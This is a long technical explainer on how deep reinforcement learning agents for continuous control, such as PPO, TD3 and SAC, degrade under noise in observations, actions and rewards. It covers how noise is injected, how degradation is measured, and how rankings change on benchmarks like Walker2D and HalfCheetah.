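# Noise in observations, actions and rewards: how robust deep reinforcement learning agents are, and what clean benchmarks miss

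## Continuous-control agents and the benchmarks that rank them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and in continuous control those actions are real numbers, such as the torque at a robot's knee, rather than choices from a short list of moves. Researchers develop and rank continuous-control algorithms mostly in physics simulators, where sensor readings are exact, motors deliver the commanded torque and the reward follows its formula exactly. Real sensors are noisy and sometimes blocked, as Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, which proposed a common set of 31 test tasks. Robustness to noise is how much of its performance an agent keeps when small random errors enter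 its observations, actions or rewards.

### Once round the loop

Walker2D is a simulated two-legged robot with a torso, two legs and six powered hinges, and its task is to walk forward. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page gives the full specification. At each step the agent receives an observation of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles and nine velocities. It answers with an action, six torques between -1 and 1. The simulator then runs the physics forward by 0.008 seconds, which produces the next state, and returns a new observation together with a reward:

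reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright. A robot moving at 3 metres per second with every torque at 0.5 earns 1 + 3 − 0.0015 = 3.9985 for that step. An episode ends when the torso leaves the height range of 0.8 to 2 metres, when it tilts by more than one radian, or after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds).

This set-up is formally a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution of starting states, usually with a discount factor and a time limit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Walker2D's observation leaves out only how far along the track the robot has travelled, so one exact reading contains practically everything relevant. Noise obscures some of that information, so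 Duan and colleagues classed tasks with noisy sensors as partially observable, meaning that the agent has to combine past observations and actions to work out the current state.

The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a random (or stochastic) policy draws the action from a probability distribution. Learning aims at a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward:

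R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. On Walker2D, 100 steps is less than a second. Published scores are usually the undiscounted sum of an episode's rewards.

Most of the algorithms discussed here learn a second network next to the policy. This is the critic, written Q(s, a), which predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Waiting for whole episodes to finish would make training it slow, so the critic learns from single steps. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes a temporal-difference target:

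y = r + γ Q′(s′, π′(s′))

Here Q′ and π′ are separate, slowly updated copies of the critic and the policy, which keep the target from changing abruptly. Training moves Q(s, a) toward y, then moves the policy toward actions with higher Q-values. If the robot has fallen, no reward can follow and the target is just r. If the episode ran out of time, the future term should stay. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) discuss this distinction at some length in *Gymnasium* because older software did not clearly separate the two cases.

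Only the reward r in this target is measured. The rest is the critic's own estimate, so its errors feed into its later training. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that such a critic ends up predicting the return minus the discounted sum of future errors.

The last component is the replay buffer, which stores many past steps, each as a state, action, reward and next state. Consecutive steps of a walking robot are very similar, and networks train badly on such sequences. The algorithm therefore trains on small random batches from the buffer, which breaks up the sequence and lets it use each step many times.

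### Four algorithms

An on-policy algorithm learns only from data that its current policy has just collected. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from steps taken by older versions of the policy, so it can use a replay buffer.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy, so it collects a batch of steps, makes several passes over it and then gathers fresh data. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) gave it a stochastic policy, in which the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the agent draws its action from that distribution. Clipping removes any gain from making an action much more or less probable than it was when the batch was collected (typically by more than 20%). PPO's single critic predicts return from the state alone and is used to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

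*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy and one critic. A deterministic policy does not explore on its own, so the agent adds random noise to its actions during training. The policy learns by following the critic's gradient, so errors in the critic can pass into the policy. *HypEMBER* (2026), a paper on robust control, gives this as the source of DDPG's overestimated values and unstable learning.

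Fujimoto and colleagues designed twin delayed DDPG (TD3) to reduce DDPG's overestimation of action values. Even if the errors in a set of estimates average to zero, the largest estimate still tends to be too high, and a policy trained to maximize estimated value will favor actions whose values are overestimated. TD3 therefore trains two critics and builds the target from the lower of their two predictions, while keeping DDPG's deterministic policy and replay buffer. It also updates the policy only once for every two critic updates, and adds a little Gaussian noise (scale 0.2, cut off at ±0.5) to the target action so that similar actions get similar values and the policy cannot settle on a narrow, spurious peak.

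Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy like DDPG and TD3, but its policy is stochastic. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) added a bonus to the reward for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choice of actions is. A weight called the temperature sets the importance of the bonus relative to the task reward. SAC also uses two critics and takes the lower prediction. In testing, it usually takes the mean action instead of sampling one.

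The papers that introduced two of these designs give reasons to expect robustness. Fujimoto and colleagues suggested that target smoothing should favour actions that still work when slightly disturbed, and Haarnoja and colleagues cited earlier theory that policies trained with an entropy bonus tolerate errors in the model and in the estimates. The main comparisons in both papers used standard simulated tasks, which tested neither expectation.

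### The simulators

Most of these tasks run on MuJoCo ("multi-joint dynamics with contact"), a physics engine that Google DeepMind maintains. The engine only computes motion, so a benchmark has to add the robots, the rewards and the rules for ending an episode.

Gymnasium, the maintained successor of OpenAI Gym, gives every task the same two commands: "reset" starts an episode, and "step" takes an action and returns the next observation and reward. Its MuJoCo collection has eleven tasks, including Walker2D. Each task has a version number because changes to it can change scores. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2D, for instance, the robot's two feet had different friction.

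The DeepMind Control Suite is the other common benchmark. In *DeepMind Control Suite*, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) kept the reward at every step of the benchmark tasks between 0 and 1 and fixed episodes at 1,000 steps, so scores cannot exceed 1,000. Gymnasium's tasks have no common scale. A good agent scores around 9,000 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and about -4 on Reacher, a robot arm whose rewards are penalties.

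These simulators contain very little randomness, which is their most important property for the study of noise. In the Control Suite, the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action. Tassa and colleagues varied the starting state to stop agents from memorising one sequence of movements, and some tasks also place a target at random. Gymnasium's interface permits random physics, but the Walker2D specification lists only one source of randomness, a shift of at most 0.005 in each starting position and velocity. If the policy is deterministic, the starting state then determines the rest of the episode.

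In 2016, Duan and colleagues proposed 31 tasks, five of which combined Gaussian noise on the observations with a delay on the actions. However, TD3, SAC and PPO became known for their results on tasks without this noise or delay.

### How a clean score comes about

A clean score is the average return an agent earns in the simulator with no noise added. Researchers fix a training budget, often a million steps, and train several copies of the agent that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial network weights and every later random draw. At intervals they pause training, switch off the exploration noise and run some test episodes. They add up the rewards in each episode, then average these totals over episodes and seeds.

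Papers compute their scores in quite different ways. Fujimoto and colleagues trained for a million steps with ten seeds and ran ten test episodes every 5,000 steps. Haarnoja and colleagues used five seeds and a single test episode every 1,000 steps. Schulman and colleagues used three seeds per task and averaged the last 100 episodes of each run. Tassa and colleagues ran 15 seeds for 100 million steps for the Control Suite's DDPG baseline.

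Fujimoto and colleagues' results are an example of a ranking. Each figure is the highest average return reached within a million steps, rounded, and the DDPG figures are for the version the team tuned itself.

| Task | TD3 | DDPG | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 | 8,577 | 1,795 | 2,347 |
| Hopper | 3,564 | 1,860 | 2,165 | 2,997 |
| Walker2D | 4,683 | 3,098 | 3,318 | 1,284 |
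| Ant | 4,372 | 889 | 1,083 | 655 |

Under the current reward formula, TD3's score of 4,683 on Walker2D corresponds to walking at about 3.7 metres per second for the full eight-second episode. TD3 scores highest on all four tasks, while DDPG is second on HalfCheetah, SAC on Hopper, and PPO on Walker2D and Ant.

Published rankings differ even without noise. Haarnoja and colleagues, running their own code, found that SAC matched the other methods on the easier tasks and did much better on the harder ones. Fujimoto and colleagues discussed the discrepancy in their supplement. Tuning also makes a large difference. On HalfCheetah, the standard DDPG code scored 3,306, while the tuned version of the same algorithm scored 8,577.

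In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 copies each of PPO and SAC on 59 Gymnasium and Control Suite tasks, giving PPO ten million steps and SAC one million. On the 48 Control Suite tasks, PPO scored slightly higher averaged over all of training (28.1% of the maximum score against 26.8%), but SAC led over the last 100,000 steps (32.5% against 29.9%). Identically configured copies also differed widely, and on one pendulum task about 30% of the PPO runs failed. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, newer methods that also learn a model of the physics, scored higher than both, reaching about 48% over the last 100,000 of their half a million training steps.

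A gap of a few percent between two clean scores is weak evidence that one algorithm is better than the other. The gap between 4,683 and 1,284 is stronger evidence, and differences of that size usually guide the choice of an algorithm.

### Where noise can enter

The observations, actions and rewards that pass between agent and environment can each contain errors. Gymnasium's functional interface makes it easy to see where these errors can enter, because it computes the observation, the next state and the reward in separate functions.

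Observation noise corrupts the readings the agent receives from the simulator. It doesn't change the robot's true posture, but the policy acts on a wrong reading, which also goes into the replay buffer during training. Action noise changes the agent's command before it reaches the simulator, so it directly alters the robot's motion. Reward noise corrupts the reward the learner receives, which is the r in the temporal-difference target. It doesn't affect the current movement, so it can do harm only while the agent is still learning.

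Action noise, as used here, differs from the noise that DDPG and TD3 add to their own actions in order to explore. With exploration noise, the buffer stores the action the robot executed, noise included, and the noise is switched off for testing. With action noise, the buffer stores the command, but the motors do something slightly different. TD3 also uses smoothing noise, but only to calculate the target, so no robot ever executes it.

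The scores in the table come from tasks with exact observations, actions and rewards. Would the algorithms rank in the same order if these signals contained small errors?

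## How noise is injected and degradation measured

Researchers usually inject noise through a wrapper, a thin layer of code around the simulator that leaves the physics unchanged. It accepts the same "reset" and "step" commands as the simulator and alters the signals going in and out. The wrapper doesn't depend on the robot or the algorithm, so a few lines of code are enough to test any agent on any task. However, wrappers differ between studies, so the same reported noise level can mean different things.

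### One step through the wrapper

With noise in all three channels, a step runs as follows:

1. The simulator produces the exact observation o. The wrapper adds a random error and gives the agent õ = o + n₁.
2. The policy chooses a command from that reading, a = π(õ).
3. The wrapper adds a random error to the command and cuts the result back to the allowed range, ã = clip(a + n₂, −1, 1). A command of 0.95 with an error of 0.1 becomes 1, not 1.05.
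4. The simulator executes ã and computes the next observation o′ and the exact reward r.
5. The wrapper returns õ′ = o′ + n₃ and r̃ = r + n₄.
6. If the agent is still learning, it stores õ, a, r̃ and õ′ in its replay buffer.

With noise injected, the critic's target becomes y = r̃ + γQ′(õ′, π′(õ′)), where r̃ is the noisy reward and õ′ is the noisy next observation. The experimenter should still sum the exact rewards r, because the aim is to measure how well the robot moved. Most studies add noise to one channel at a time (observations, actions or rewards) to identify which one caused a drop in performance.

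ADIN Lab's *Source code for objectrl.utils.environment.noisy_wrappers* (2025) follows this scheme for observations and actions. It draws a separate Gaussian error for every sensor reading and every motor, and clips the action to its limits. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of more than sixty tasks. Robust-Gymnasium's *Observation Disruptor* instead draws one random number per step and adds it to every reading, so all the joint angles shift by the same amount and the differences between them stay exact. A network could in principle learn to cancel this shared error, which would be much harder with independent errors. Robust-Gymnasium's *Action Disruptor* also adds a single number to all the torques. It doesn't clip the result, so any limit has to come from the physics engine.

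Some papers use "action noise" to mean occasional large errors rather than constant small ones. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a uniformly random action replaces the policy's choice with some probability. Additive noise can also be occasional. The observation and reward wrappers in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (Khraishi and Okhrati, 2023) have a noise rate p, the probability that a given step receives any noise. At p = 0.05, the average variance of the noise is a twentieth of what its stated size suggests.

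### Uniform and Gaussian noise

Uniform noise of half-width ε is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. Its mean is 0, and its variance is the average of x² over that interval:

variance = (1/2ε) ∫ x² dx, taken from −ε to ε, = ε²/3

Uniform noise on [−ε, ε] has a standard deviation of ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. Uniform noise with ε = 0.1 therefore matches Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.058, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 matches uniform noise with ε = 0.173. In a comparison of "0.1 uniform" with "0.1 Gaussian", the Gaussian noise has three times the variance.

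Uniform noise never exceeds 1.73 standard deviations, while Gaussian noise of the same variance does so about 8% of the time and has no upper limit. An episode of HalfCheetah has 1,000 steps with 17 readings each, so with independent Gaussian errors, about 46 of the 17,000 readings will be off by more than three standard deviations. This could matter for a robot that a single bad reading can knock over.

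Gu and colleagues call the second number in their Gaussian formula a variance in one place and a standard deviation in their experiments. The library's code uses it as a standard deviation. A variance of 0.1 would instead mean a standard deviation of 0.32. Uniform noise need not be centred on zero. In one test on Ant, a four-legged robot, the same team drew it from the range 0.2 to 0.8, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.17, so most of the disturbance is a constant offset.

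### One noise size, several units

Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page lists HalfCheetah's 17 readings as a height in metres, seven angles in radians, two velocities in metres per second and seven angular velocities in radians per second. An error of 0.1 in an angle is 5.7 degrees, enough to misplace a foot, but the same 0.1 in an angular velocity is minor for a joint that swings at several radians per second.

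Sensible noise levels can differ widely between sensors. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on legged robots, sets uniform noise of ±0.01 radians for joint positions and ±1.5 radians per second for joint velocities. By that standard, a single ε of 0.1 for both would be ten times too large for the positions and fifteen times too small for the velocities. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three noisy Control Suite tasks and listed their use of one noise level for all sensors as a limitation.

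The effect of a given amount of reward noise depends on the scale of the task's rewards. An agent that scores 5,751 on HalfCheetah earns about 5.75 per step, so reward noise with σ = 0.1 is under 2% of the typical reward. On Pusher, a robot-arm task with 100 steps per episode, Khraishi and Okhrati's SAC agents averaged −22.7, or about −0.23 per step, so the same noise is more than 40% of the typical reward.

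### What clipping does to the noise

*MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling simulated musculoskeletal bodies, clips its noisy actions to the range −1 to 1, as the wrapper above does. Clipping keeps the commands legal, but near the limits it changes the noise. Suppose the policy commands full torque, a = 1. Every positive error disappears and every negative error remains, so the average executed torque is below 1:

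average shift = −ε/4 for uniform noise, and −σ/√(2π) ≈ −0.4σ for Gaussian noise

With ε = 0.1 the motor delivers 0.975 on average, and with σ = 0.1 it delivers 0.96. The variance also drops to about a third of its nominal value. A policy that mostly commands full torque in either direction therefore receives weaker noise that is biased toward zero, while a policy that commands small torques receives the full noise without bias. As a result, two algorithms can face quite different disturbances at the same stated noise level.

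### Clean or noisy training, clean or noisy testing

Noise can be present while the agent learns, while the experimenter evaluates it, or both. That gives four designs:

| Training | Testing | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | The clean score |
| Clean | Noisy | How a policy copes with noise it never met |
| Noisy | Clean | What the noise did to learning |
| Noisy | Noisy | How well the agent does when it learns under the noise it will face |

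Gu and colleagues call noise added only during testing "post-training" and noise added during both training and testing "in-training". Khraishi and Okhrati added noise only during training, because they hoped it would improve learning.

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on cart-pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The team trained PPO, and a second method that learns against simulated adversaries, at several levels of white noise and tested every policy at several levels. Policies trained with little or no noise were almost always better, even in noisy tests. Gu and colleagues found the reverse on HalfCheetah, where returns fell faster when the policy had trained without noise. A result from one of the four designs therefore can't be assumed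 to hold for another.

Two of the designs are uninformative for reward noise. A frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change, acts on the observation alone, so reward noise at test time changes only the measured return, and only slightly. Over 1,000 steps, independent errors with σ = 0.1 give a total error with a standard deviation of √1000 × 0.1 ≈ 3.2 points. The exceptions are agents that keep learning during the test or take the reward as an input.

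### Loss that no agent can avoid

Part of the loss under noise comes from the task itself, and no algorithm could avoid it. Suppose a one-step task draws its state s from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and gives a reward of −(a − s)² for action a. An agent that observes s exactly chooses a = s and loses nothing. If the agent instead receives a reading õ with added Gaussian noise of mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.5, choosing a = õ loses σ² = 0.25 on average. The best possible agent shrinks the reading toward zero, choosing a = õ/(1 + σ²), and still loses σ²/(1 + σ²) = 0.2, so only 0.05 of the 0.25 loss was avoidable.

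The best return under observation noise can never exceed the best clean return, because an agent with exact sensors could always add the same noise to its own readings. The same holds for clipped action noise, since an agent with exact motors could randomise its own commands. Reward noise with mean zero, however, leaves the expected rewards unchanged, so the best policy stays the same and an agent with enough data need not lose any return.

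A drop in return alone doesn't show how much of the loss a better agent could have avoided, a point Bordne and Biedenkapp make about observation noise when explaining why none of their methods fully prevented a decline. Researchers can calculate the avoidable loss only on benchmarks with known optimal policies.

### Measures of degradation

The simplest measure is the noisy return, the average return under noise, counted in exact rewards. Retention divides it by the clean score:

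retention = noisy return / clean score

This works only if returns are positive. An agent that falls from −20 to −40 would have a "retention" of 200%.

A normalized score avoids that problem by placing each result between a low and a high reference:

normalized score = (score − low) / (high − low)

How well a normalized score shows degradation depends on its low and high reference returns. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) fixes both for the whole task, so a return of −100 on a scale from −1,000 to 0 becomes 0.9 at any noise level. Bordne and Biedenkapp use a random agent as the low reference and the best configuration at the same noise level as the high one. This compares methods fairly within a noise level but hides the overall decline, because a method can score 1 at every level while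 its return falls sharply, as long as the others fall further.

Averaging reward per step can also hide failures. Glossop and colleagues divide each episode's return by its length, so a run that earns 0.9 per step and fails after 50 steps scores the same as one that earns 0.9 per step to the end.

To compare rankings, Kendall's tau looks at every pair of algorithms and checks whether the two lists put the pair in the same order:

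τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Here is an invented example with three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Clean score | Noisy return | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| B | 8,000 | 6,400 | 80% |
| C | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% |

The clean order is A, B, C and the noisy order is B, C, A. B stays ahead of C, but A drops below both, so one pair agrees and two disagree, which gives τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. The order by retention is C, B, A, the reverse of the clean order, so τ = −1.

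B is the best choice for someone who has to run one of these agents under this noise, because it has the highest noisy return. C keeps the largest share of its score, but it started with a lower score, and a robot that earned a few points for standing still might retain 100%. Tau is also flawed, because it ignores the size of the gaps between returns. A and C are only 500 points apart under noise, and if a few more seeds put A back ahead of C, τ would rise from −1/3 to +1/3. With three algorithms, half of all possible orders give −1/3 or lower, so a single value is weak evidence of how noise affects the ranking.

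### HalfCheetah with noise in each channel

Gu and colleagues tested PPO on HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise of mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15, using three seeds. For observations and actions, the returns below come from policies that trained without noise and met it only in testing. For rewards, the noise was present in training and absent in testing. Wibowo and colleagues collected the figures in their reanalysis:

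| Noisy channel | Phase with noise | σ | Return | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5,751 | 100% |
| Observation | Testing | 0.10 | 901 | 16% |
| Observation | Testing | 0.15 | 616 | 11% |
| Action | Testing | 0.10 | 3,790 | 66% |
| Action | Testing | 0.15 | 3,072 | 53% |
| Reward | Training | 0.10 | 6,812 | 118% |
| Reward | Training | 0.15 | 6,351 | 110% |

HalfCheetah's reward is mostly forward speed, and its episodes never end early. The clean policy ran at about 6 metres per second, but at only about 1 with observation noise of 0.10. Action noise had a much smaller effect. At σ = 0.10, it reduced the reward by 1,961 points per episode, nearly all because the robot ran worse. Only about 6 of those points came from the penalty for the extra torque that action noise adds.

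Wibowo and colleagues warn against concluding that observations are the most fragile channel, because noise with the same standard deviation does not disturb every channel equally. An error of 0.10 is 5% of a torque's full range, 5.7 degrees at a joint and under 2% of the average reward. Bordne and Biedenkapp add that the robot's dynamics absorb some of the action noise before it affects the next state. The results show that this policy could not cope with sensor errors of 0.10, but they don't establish how its robustness would compare across channels at noise levels matched for difficulty.

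The taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues makes such comparisons more precise by splitting the probability of one step into five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

An agent's interaction with its environment can be divided into five factors: the starting state, the observation, the policy as it actually runs, the next state and the reward. Observation noise changes p(o | s) and reward noise changes p(r | s, a, s′). Action noise changes p(s′ | s, a), because a is the command before noise is added, so the noise looks like random physics to the agent. The policy factor changes when, for instance, engineers round a network's numbers to fit cheaper hardware. A robustness claim should specify which factor changed and whether it changed between training and testing or during learning. In grid-world experiments that changed each factor in turn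 during learning, none of three algorithms adapted best to all five changes.

The reward rows compare differently trained policies, not one policy with and without noise, so they need to be read separately. Both policies trained with noise beat the baseline in clean tests, by 18% and 10%. Gu and colleagues suggest that disturbances in training may improve performance in ideal conditions. But with three seeds, the gain could easily be chance. Their figure caption also gives the larger training noise as 0.5 in one place and 0.15 in another.

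Khraishi and Okhrati's best setting for PPO on HalfCheetah, uniform reward noise of ±0.001 at every step, raised the average return over ten seeds from 1,686 to 2,294. That noise is less than a thousandth of the typical reward, and it may have done little more than a change of random seed would. The gain of 608 was also smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 653 between seeds, and this was the best of dozens of settings.

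## Observation noise: acting and learning on wrong readings

Wrong readings do harm in two ways. A trained policy responds to them with wrong commands, which the robot carries out. An agent that is still learning also trains its critic on them, even though many different states can produce the same reading.

### Two controllers and one noisy sensor

A point on a line shows how noise can reverse the order of two controllers. The controller has to bring the point to position 0. At each step the position x changes by the command u:

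x′ = x + u, with u = −k(x + n)

The error in the reading of x is n, and the gain k sets how strongly the controller reacts. The point starts at x = 1. The score is the sum of x² over 1,000 steps, so lower is better. A controller with k = 1 corrects for the whole measured distance in one step, and one with k = 0.2 corrects for a fifth of it.

Without noise, k = 1 brings the position to 0 after one step, so the cost is 1. With k = 0.2, the position is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so the cost is 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … = 1/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.78.

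With noise, the position follows x′ = (1 − k)x − kn. The new error is independent of the current position, so the variances add. If V is the variance of the position and σ² the variance of the noise, then:

V′ = (1 − k)²V + k²σ²

After some steps V stops changing. Setting V′ = V gives the stationary variance:

V = k²σ² / (1 − (1 − k)²) = kσ² / (2 − k)

For k = 1 this is σ², because the controller sets the position to minus the latest error at every step. For k = 0.2 it is σ²/9, because the position is a weighted average of many past errors, which partly cancel.

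Uniform noise of half-width 0.1 has a variance of 0.1²/3 = 0.00333. The expected costs are:

k = 1: 1 + 999 × 0.00333 ≈ 4.33

k = 0.2: 2.78 + 997 × 0.00037 ≈ 3.15

The second line has 997 because the variance takes a few steps to build up. The controller that was almost three times better without noise is now worse than the other one.

| Half-width of the noise | Cost of k = 1 | Cost of k = 0.2 |
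|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.78 |
| 0.05 | 1.83 | 2.87 |
| 0.1 | 4.33 | 3.15 |
| 0.2 | 14.32 | 4.26 |

The costs are equal at a half-width of about 0.077. Only the variance matters here, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.045 has the same effect. This crossing point also depends on episode length, because slowness adds to the slow controller's cost only at the start, while noise adds to the fast controller's cost at every step. Over 100 steps instead of 1,000, the crossing point would be near 0.25.

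A low gain helps only if the sensor's errors vary. If the sensor always reads 0.1 too high, both controllers settle at −0.1, whatever their gain. Over 1,000 steps, the squared distances from zero add up to 10.99 with k = 1 and 12.26 with k = 0.2, so the fast controller again does better.

### Steep policies

A neural network policy has many slopes in place of k. A small error n in the readings changes the action by about Jn, where J is the Jacobian, a table with one slope for each pair of reading and action. Walker2D has 17 readings and 6 torques, so its table has 102 entries. If one of these slopes is 5, an error of 0.1 in that reading changes the torque by 0.5, a quarter of its full range.

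Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the speed at which the action changes into two parts:

speed of action change ≤ ‖J · (change of state)‖ + ‖J‖ · ‖change of noise‖

The first part is the policy's response to the robot's motion, and the robot needs this response to walk. The second part is jitter. Independent errors are drawn anew at each step, so a steep policy, whose actions change a lot when its observations change slightly, produces a lot of jitter.

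Learned policies tend to react sharply to small changes in their readings because they train against the critic's estimates. According to *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), errors in those estimates push the policy toward extreme outputs, and noisy sensors then make the robot jitter. Training in an exact simulator also does little to discourage sharp reactions to changes that the simulator never produces in the readings.

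Ahn and colleagues trained PPO ten times per task without noise, then added independent uniform noise to the readings in testing. They scaled the noise to each sensor, so a level of 0.30 means a half-width of 30% of that reading's normal standard deviation. They also tested versions of PPO with added penalties: CAPS penalises actions that differ between similar or consecutive states, and LipsNet++ penalises steep slopes directly. Some of the average returns were:

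| Task | Policy | No noise | Level 0.30 | Level 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 2,658 | 1,852 | 1,343 |
| Hopper | PPO with CAPS | 2,440 | 2,040 | 1,500 |
| Hopper | PPO with LipsNet++ | 1,878 | 1,487 | 1,228 |
| Walker2D | PPO | 3,510 | 2,851 | 1,652 |
| Walker2D | PPO with CAPS | 3,626 | 3,327 | 2,398 |
| Walker2D | PPO with LipsNet++ | 2,344 | 2,425 | 2,109 |

On Walker2D, plain PPO and LipsNet++ show a pattern similar to that of the two controllers. PPO leads by 1,166 points without noise but trails by 457 at noise level 0.50, where it retains 47% of its clean score and LipsNet++ retains 90%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap at level 0.50 but not in the clean test, so there is stronger evidence for PPO's clean lead than for the reversal. CAPS also overtakes plain PPO on Hopper as noise increases, again with overlapping intervals.

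On Hopper, LipsNet++ loses a smaller share of its return than PPO does, but it still scores lower at every noise level. A policy whose return changes little with noise can still be a poor one, as k = 0.2 is when the noise is small.

### Errors that feed back

In the two-controller example the loop damps every error, because each step multiplies it by 1 − k. Walking robots can do the opposite. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which a tiny difference between two runs grows:

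difference after t steps ≈ initial difference × e^(λt)

A negative λ means the two runs converge. For the controller with k = 0.2, λ = ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22. If λ is positive but the runs stay within a bounded set of states, the system is chaotic, and nobody can predict its long-term course from an approximate reading.

Young and Pugeault trained SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on seven Control Suite tasks with three seeds each. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but all three algorithms had positive exponents on the walker and cheetah tasks. The exponent was zero when the robots received no commands, so the trained policies caused the divergence.

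In one example, SAC controlled a walker from starting positions that differed only in torso tilt, by 0.0005 degrees either way. The runs diverged after about 50 steps and ended with clearly different total rewards. DreamerV3's exponent on the walking task was 0.16, so a difference grows tenfold about every 14 steps. Its average reward was still 949 out of 1,000, which shows that a chaotic gait can earn a high reward.

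It is less clear how much of the loss under noise comes from this growth. Young and Pugeault trained a version of DreamerV3 with a penalty on the growth, then tested it and the unpenalised version with Gaussian observation noise. The penalised version did better on four of six tasks. But the exponent fell most, from 0.17 to 0.07, on the standing task, where performance under noise hardly changed. On cart-pole swing-up, performance under noise improved even though the exponent rose slightly.

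### Some readings matter more than others

A single noise level for all sensors hides large differences between them. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, took a PPO policy for Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, and added a constant offset to one reading at a time. Each figure is an average over 20 episodes, and the return without an offset was 3,548:

| Shifted reading | Offset 0.2 | Offset 0.3 | Offset 0.4 |
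|---|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
| Height | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Vertical speed | 3,035 | 1,968 | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |

A wrong torso angle hardly affects the policy. An offset of 0.2 in the height reading reduces its return by 39%, while an offset of 0.2 in the angular velocity reading reduces it by only 4%. At 0.4, an error in angular velocity does the most damage of all the readings, so which sensor matters most depends on the size of the error. The readings are in different units, and the offsets are constant. Random errors of the same size would probably do less harm because they partly cancel.

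The effect of observation errors also depends on how they combine across readings. On HalfCheetah, Chen and colleagues compared random uniform errors with errors chosen by a trained attacker, both limited to ±0.10 per reading. Random errors reduced PPO's discounted return by 9%, from 421.5 to 382.9, while the attacker reduced it by 60%. Random noise rarely produces the combination of errors to which a policy is most sensitive, so a policy can pass a random test and still have serious weaknesses.

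PPO lost only 24% under random errors, even at ±0.20. The PPO policy that Gu and colleagues tested on the same robot lost 84% under Gaussian noise of slightly smaller variance. The measures differ, since a discounted return gives late rewards little weight. The errors may also differ, because Gu and colleagues' benchmark code adds one shared error to all readings. The two policies also came from different training runs. The algorithm and noise level are therefore not enough to predict the loss.

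Sensitivity also changes from moment to moment. A robot about to fall can tolerate less error than one standing firmly. Chen and colleagues calculated, for each state a policy visits, how large an error each reading can contain before the estimated loss exceeds a set tolerance. These limits varied widely between readings and between training algorithms. The actual loss stayed within the tolerance in 77% of their 48 tests, so the limits are only a rough guide.

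### When a reading no longer identifies the state

If the sensor in the two-controller example reads 0.05 and its noise has a half-width of 0.1, the true position could be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.15, so the correct move could be left or right. Noisy sensors make a task partially observable because the current reading alone doesn't determine the state. Earlier readings and commands would narrow down the position.

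The record of readings and actions grows at every step. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the standard way to compress it, a belief state, which is the probability of each possible true state given the whole record. If the physics is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the Kalman filter computes the belief state exactly.

History can be worth a great deal. In the two-controller example, let the gain be 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. After t steps the position is minus the average of the first t errors, with variance σ²/t. With noise of half-width 0.1, the total cost is:

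1 + 0.00333 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/999) ≈ 1.025

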